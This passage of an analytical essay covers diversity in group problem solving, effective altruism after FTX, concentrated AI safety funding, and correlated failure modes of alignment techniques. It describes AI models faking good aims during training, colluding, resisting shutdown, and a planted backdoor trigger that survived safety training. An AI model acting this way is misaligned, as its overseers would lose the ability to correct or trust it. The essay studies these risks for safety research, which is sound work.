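If all four starts are equally likely, Solver 1 scores 0.75 on average and each of the others 0.69. But a team of Solver 1s that starts at a gets to b and stops. If Solver 2 replaces one of them, the team goes from a to b to c to d. The team then reaches the best solution from every start, even though Solver 2 has a lower average score than the Solver 1 it replaced.

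Solver 3 is as good on average as Solver 2 and differs from Solver 1, but adding Solver 3 to a team of Solver 1s doesn't help, because both types get stuck at b. So a team gains from a new member who can make progress where the others can't, which is also how Romaniega reads the theorem. Critics of EA therefore need to show which problems its present members are stuck on and who could solve them.

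The mathematician Abigail Thompson had objected to the theorem earlier, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), where she called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She pointed out that the theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, which Hong and Page had not ruled out, and used examples to show how little the corrected version proves. The replies mostly defended the computer simulations that Hong and Page had published alongside the proof. The philosopher Daniel Singer, for instance, argued that the random groups in those simulations won because they were diverse, whereas Thompson had attributed their success to randomness. Romaniega was not persuaded, and proved a rival theorem, without the copies, in which ability beats diversity.

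*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the simulations, in which each agent searches a ring of solutions for the highest value using its own rule for how far ahead to look. Diverse teams of middling agents could outperform uniform teams of top performers. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the best individual searchers tend to search in similar ways, so they stop in the same places. This similarity matters only if the problem has many solutions that are better than their neighbors but not the best overall, and if there are many different ways to search.

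How much diversity helps also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating a quantity, but less for solving hard technical problems. EA involves both kinds of task. Diversity should help more with judging how likely a pandemic is than with designing a vaccine.

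The experiments on real groups have fared less well than the essay implies. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks and found that groups good at one tended to be good at the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to members' intelligence and more closely related to how evenly they took turns speaking and how well they read other people's emotions. The essay draws on this work to argue that social skill often matters more than skill at the task.

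*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. The factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other group tasks. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06, but that figure came from five samples, and earlier reviews of a larger literature had put the correlation at 0.28.

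A later experiment in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) found two factors instead of one. It found no significant effect of turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women, but with only 29 groups it could easily have missed modest effects. Woolley's team had earlier combined 22 of its own studies and again found a single factor, but left out other researchers' tests. The measure of social perceptiveness is also doubtful. It asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that too many people score near the top for it to tell them apart. All these groups had two to six members who worked together for an hour or two, so the results are weak evidence about a movement of thousands.

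The essay also recommends diversity "along essentially all dimensions", including age and cultural background. Yang and Sandberg were writing about diversity of knowledge and ways of thinking, and they add that a diverse group needs common goals and some shared beliefs. Pressure from Halstead led to a concession that the essay had overstated the point. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns against this kind of shift from one sort of diversity to another. Varied backgrounds do not guarantee varied methods, though they sometimes bring relevant knowledge. People in a village where a charity distributes bed nets know things the charity does not about how their neighbours use them. Fairness is also a reason to recruit more widely, whether or not doing so makes the movement's judgements more accurate.

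### What the FTX collapse shows

The essay quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking body for long-term causes, had foreseen the threat to the fund's own existence. Cowen concluded that its people were probably not very good at predicting existential risks either. Halstead called this a play on words, since predicting human extinction and predicting a donor's bankruptcy require different knowledge. Other commenters thought the failure still suggested poor judgement about risk in general. It probably does, but only weakly, just as a climate scientist's failure to insure her house would be weak evidence against her climate models.

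People outside EA were fooled too. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital invested in FTX and published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, and a large Canadian teachers' pension fund also lost money. None of these investors had adopted longtermism or utilitarianism, so we don't need those beliefs to explain why people missed the fraud. Professional investors are also the obvious outsiders to consult about a financial company, and many of them would have given EA's members the same wrong answer.

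Two other facts support the critics more strongly. The first is that a pseudonymous entry in an EA contest for criticism of the movement had warned about the dangers of relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize. Forum users heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to distrust him, and its author eventually deleted it. This is only one case, and any large movement will also receive warnings that turn out to be wrong, but it is the kind of case we would expect if dissenters were penalized.

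The second is how much the movement depended on FTX. Even without detecting the fraud, people could have seen that a young cryptocurrency fortune might vanish. Venture capitalists spread their money because they expect some of their companies to fail, but many EA projects had few other potential funders. The essay argues that simply tracing who relied on whose money would have exposed the problem, and it reports no known case of anyone in EA putting a probability on FTX collapsing. FTX is therefore better evidence about concentrated funding than about a shared philosophy.

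### Reform and the value of agreement

Halstead thinks the essay undervalues the advantages of working with like-minded people. He had worked in organisations that mixed EA members with others and found that the mix made the work much harder. For example, two colleagues who disagree about whether AI progress should slow down will struggle to run a project on AI policy. The authors accept that a team needs some agreement but think EA has far too much of it.

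They propose, among other things, that EA should pay its critics, give every forum user an equal vote, break up the large funders within three years and make funding decisions collectively within five. Halstead objected that if members controlled Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion, people would join in order to spend it. The authors replied that the vote could go to people who had shown commitment, for example by donating for years or working at an EA organisation. But this would give power to people who had already passed the filter that the essay blames for the movement's narrowness. Similarly, another commenter noted that an organisation that hired more outsiders and let its staff run it might stop being an EA organisation.

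The movement has not adopted the larger proposals. Forum users now vote each year on how to divide a small donation fund, which resembles Cremer's suggestion of starting with small pots of money. But in April 2025 they were still debating whether any leaders should be elected. In the survey that Longterm Wiki summarises, 46% of respondents wanted more structural change than had taken place.

One commenter, who favoured moderate reform, made what may be the best case for leaving EA distinctive. The commenter argued that EA provides a small share of the money in fields such as global health, and is useful because it looks for what larger donors miss. Making EA more like those donors would increase diversity within the movement but reduce it across the field. A simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019)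 supports the general idea. Networks did best in the long run when agents with similar knowledge were placed close together, because this preserved different bodies of knowledge across the network.

This defence works only where EA is one group among many. *Doing EA Better* describes Open Philanthropy's role in many areas of existential risk as "almost hegemonic", and a researcher in those areas who fell out with EA's funders would have few others to ask for money.

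## Is alignment research too concentrated, and would its methods fail together?

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, gets most of its charitable money from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72%. Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, 54% of it from Coefficient.

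A standard way to summarise concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

The effective number of funders is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, on a measure that would count ten equal funders as ten. These would also be the effective numbers of independent judgements behind the field's grants if funders' errors were independent and each funder's opinion carried weight in proportion to its money. Funders who hire from the same circles probably share some errors, which would make the real numbers lower. But one funder can also draw on several people's judgements, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in 2026 with twelve part-time recommenders.

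The figures are rough because many are estimates and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If only $700 million of it went to AI safety, the effective number would rise from 3.0 to about 3.9. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Counting that money as Coefficient's would lower the number from 3.0 to 2.9.

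Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The $250 million it is expected to give is a guess, because it has not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without that money, the 2026 figure would be 2.4. The totals also exclude AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

An adviser to large donors argued in 2026 that two funders of Coefficient's present size would be better than one twice as big. The adviser thinks the best test of concentration is whether anyone could replace the main funder if it withdrew, and that for many grantees nobody could. One grant officer's uncertain decision can then force an organisation to close, and a scandal at one funder can endanger a whole field. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, which fits the complaint in *Doing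 EA Better* that dependence on a few funders discourages dissent. The adviser runs an advisory firm and a fund that could both gain if donors spread their money more widely, and acknowledges this conflict of interest.

The main objection is that more independent funders make it more likely that someone will back a harmful project. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a project, its chance of getting money is 5% with one funder, 23% with five and 54% with fifteen. But having more funders also makes good projects more likely to get money. If each funder has an even chance of rejecting a good project, a lone funder turns it down half the time, while five all turn it down only 3% of the time. So the best number of funders depends on whether the field loses more from harmful projects or from good ones that go unfunded. The adviser proposes a handful of large funders who compare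 notes, which would stop some bad grants but also make the funders' judgements less independent.

### How the field forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began studying the AI safety community in 2022 and published their account in 2024. They say the community maintains its beliefs through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, its own research papers and prize competitions. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits tend to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and to share much of effective altruism's reading list, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Researchers post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Funding also draws in outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors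 took money from FTX's Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as just another grant.

This account explains how a mistaken premise could spread, but it doesn't show that any premise is mistaken. Ahmed is also a firm critic who regards much of the alarm about AI as hype. Many prominent alignment researchers know Bostrom's arguments well and accept only parts of them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, found more disagreement on basic questions than outsiders might expect.

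Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises similar concerns, even though Coefficient is the publication's main funder. Researchers, grantmakers and laboratory staff are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many share offices, homes and friends. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

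Academia also contributed to this isolation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

Still, isolation gives outsiders few chances to catch mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with one coder, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

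AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, could supply some outside scrutiny. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025. About 74% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two communities. The separation is less sharp than these figures suggest, because by the study's keyword count, about half of the authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

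### Did interpretability become a fashion?

The most public dispute about herding in alignment research concerns mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what neural networks compute internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested in 2024 that academics had joined in partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

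Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work, according to Transformer. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to apply simpler tools to specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. If money and prestige did cause the surge, they evidently did not prevent researchers from changing course, although one laboratory's change of direction could also start the next trend.

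Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the survey that description comes from, is the best evidence that alignment researchers pursue many different ideas. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because its compilers looked harder. One of its pages, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), counts 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six on corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown.

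But agendas can differ in technique and still depend on the same assumptions. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Inoculation prompting asks a model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that this does not lead to worse misbehaviour. The survey's entries on them, *Inference-time* (2025) and *Inoculation prompting* (2025), contain the same long list of assumptions, word for word. One is that models cannot easily deceive people without practice. If that is false, both agendas could fail.

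The identical wording in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) may only mean that its compilers reused one summary for a whole family of agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader found invented titles in one entry. The survey is useful for seeing what work the field includes, but it is a poor measure of how independent the agendas are.

### Seven techniques and their failure modes

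Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tackle the problem of independence directly. They take seven alignment techniques and ask which failure modes each one has, where a failure mode is a condition under which a safety technique has a real chance of not working. The techniques are:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people judge a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely.
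- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI does much or all of the judging, guided by principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.
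- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and modify them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

The table is based on one published by Dung and Mai. A cross means the technique may fail under that condition, a dash means it should not fail, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

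| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Amplification | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not bear the cost of safety | – | – | – | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | ? |
| Models learn early to fake good aims | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | ✗ | – |
| AI systems collude | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | ? |
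| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Judging work is little easier than doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Lessons from training generalise dangerously | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes because they work in much the same way. Each uses feedback to adjust a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. If the model has learned to deceive before the feedback starts, it can behave well in training to avoid being changed. Whoever gives the feedback must be able to recognise a good answer, which becomes harder as models take on work their supervisors could not do. Good behaviour on the training examples also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Because these three techniques are cheap and easy to add to existing systems, developers have the strongest incentive to use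 the techniques whose failure modes overlap most.

The published paper contradicts itself in places, as an earlier preprint did. Its table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says the technique may be prone to both. If the text is right, amplification has four failure modes instead of two. The discussion says representation engineering is vulnerable only to early deception, but the table and the detailed analysis also list dangerous generalisation. For Scientist AI, the table marks extreme abilities as an uncertain failure mode, while the text counts them as a failure mode.

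The table may also exaggerate the overlap. Dung and Mai looked for general failure modes, which many techniques are likely to share, and left out those specific to one technique. They also left out safety testing and the monitoring of finished systems, which may fail in different circumstances. Some crosses in the same row stand for different dangers. RLHF fails when a model becomes too capable for people to judge, even if it improves slowly, whereas RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail when a new model is suddenly much more capable than the AI supervising it.

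The analysis is theoretical, and its authors call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". They cite one experiment in which several methods failed together. Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a language model misbehave, then treated the model with RLHF, with training on examples of good behaviour, and with adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even in combination, these techniques could fail to remove the hidden behaviour. The experimenters knew that the training had failed because they had planted the flaw themselves. The second of the three tests requires this kind of outside evidence, but the flaw here was artificial, and nobody knows how often similar flaws arise naturally.

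Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, since in the table the two share only one definite failure mode, dangerous generalisation. But nobody has yet trained a leading general-purpose system with debate, and nobody knows whether the two techniques would work together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the common failure modes, but they require sacrifices that companies racing each other are unlikely to make. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might make them. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve, in case models start resisting shutdown and developers need a different way to train them.

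### How much protection do ten layers give?

Overlap matters because AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several protections so that safety holds even if some fail. Dung and Mai imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, the probability is one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

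In a less extreme case, each of the ten layers still fails 10% of the time overall, but one condition, such as a model that has learned to fake good aims, defeats every layer at once. If that condition has a probability of 1%, the chance that all ten layers fail is about one in a hundred, which is a hundred million times the chance for independent layers. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared condition.

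In this example, the failures of any two layers have a correlation of only about 0.09, so layers can look nearly independent in ordinary testing and still share a disastrous weakness. Extra layers of the same kind soon stop helping. Two layers fail together 1.8% of the time, three 1.1%, and ten 1.0%. Adding one layer that also fails 10% of the time but is unaffected by the shared condition would cut the risk to about one in a thousand. This is why Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique can deserve more research money than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances.

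### When similar systems are safer

Similarity can also make AI safer. The leading laboratories train the same broad type of neural network on similar text, and mostly build similar products from it. Alignment researchers can therefore apply much of what they learn from one laboratory's system to the others. If one laboratory used transformers and another used symbolic reasoning, researchers would need two sets of interpretability tools, with half as many people working on each.

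Similar systems may also lower the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose four laboratories use four unrelated designs, each with a 5% chance of being catastrophically dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is about 19%. If all four laboratories share one such design, and it is dangerous either at every laboratory or at none, the chance is 5%.

This is compatible with the case for varied safety techniques. A stack of protections works if any one layer holds, so the layers should fail at different times. But one dangerous AI system may be enough for a catastrophe, so it helps if the systems are either all safe or all dangerous. The benefit depends on one dangerous system being about as bad as four. If a safe system at one laboratory could help contain a dangerous one elsewhere, different designs would be more useful. Otherwise, the ideal might be similar AI systems protected by very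 different safety techniques.

### The same AI assistants

Alignment researchers' own use of AI is a newer source of shared error. Many now rely on the same few models to write code, plan experiments and discuss ideas. Work that the models do badly becomes slow by comparison, which gives researchers a reason to avoid it. Any bias in the models toward one theory or method could also become everyone's starting point. Fazelpour and colleagues' simulated teams had similar trouble when they all took the same advice on tightly connected problems. The effect on alignment research is plausible, but the argument for it rests on reasoning rather than measurements.

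There is better evidence that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In RLAIF, this could train a model to repeat an unsafe answer. The risk grows in safety testing if the model grading a test, or a closely related one, also helped design it.

Funders could help by setting aside some money for research that current models are bad at, and by paying some people to check important results without AI help. A different company's model could check the results faster than those people, but it would catch fewer mistakes than an independent check, because models from different companies share many of their errors.
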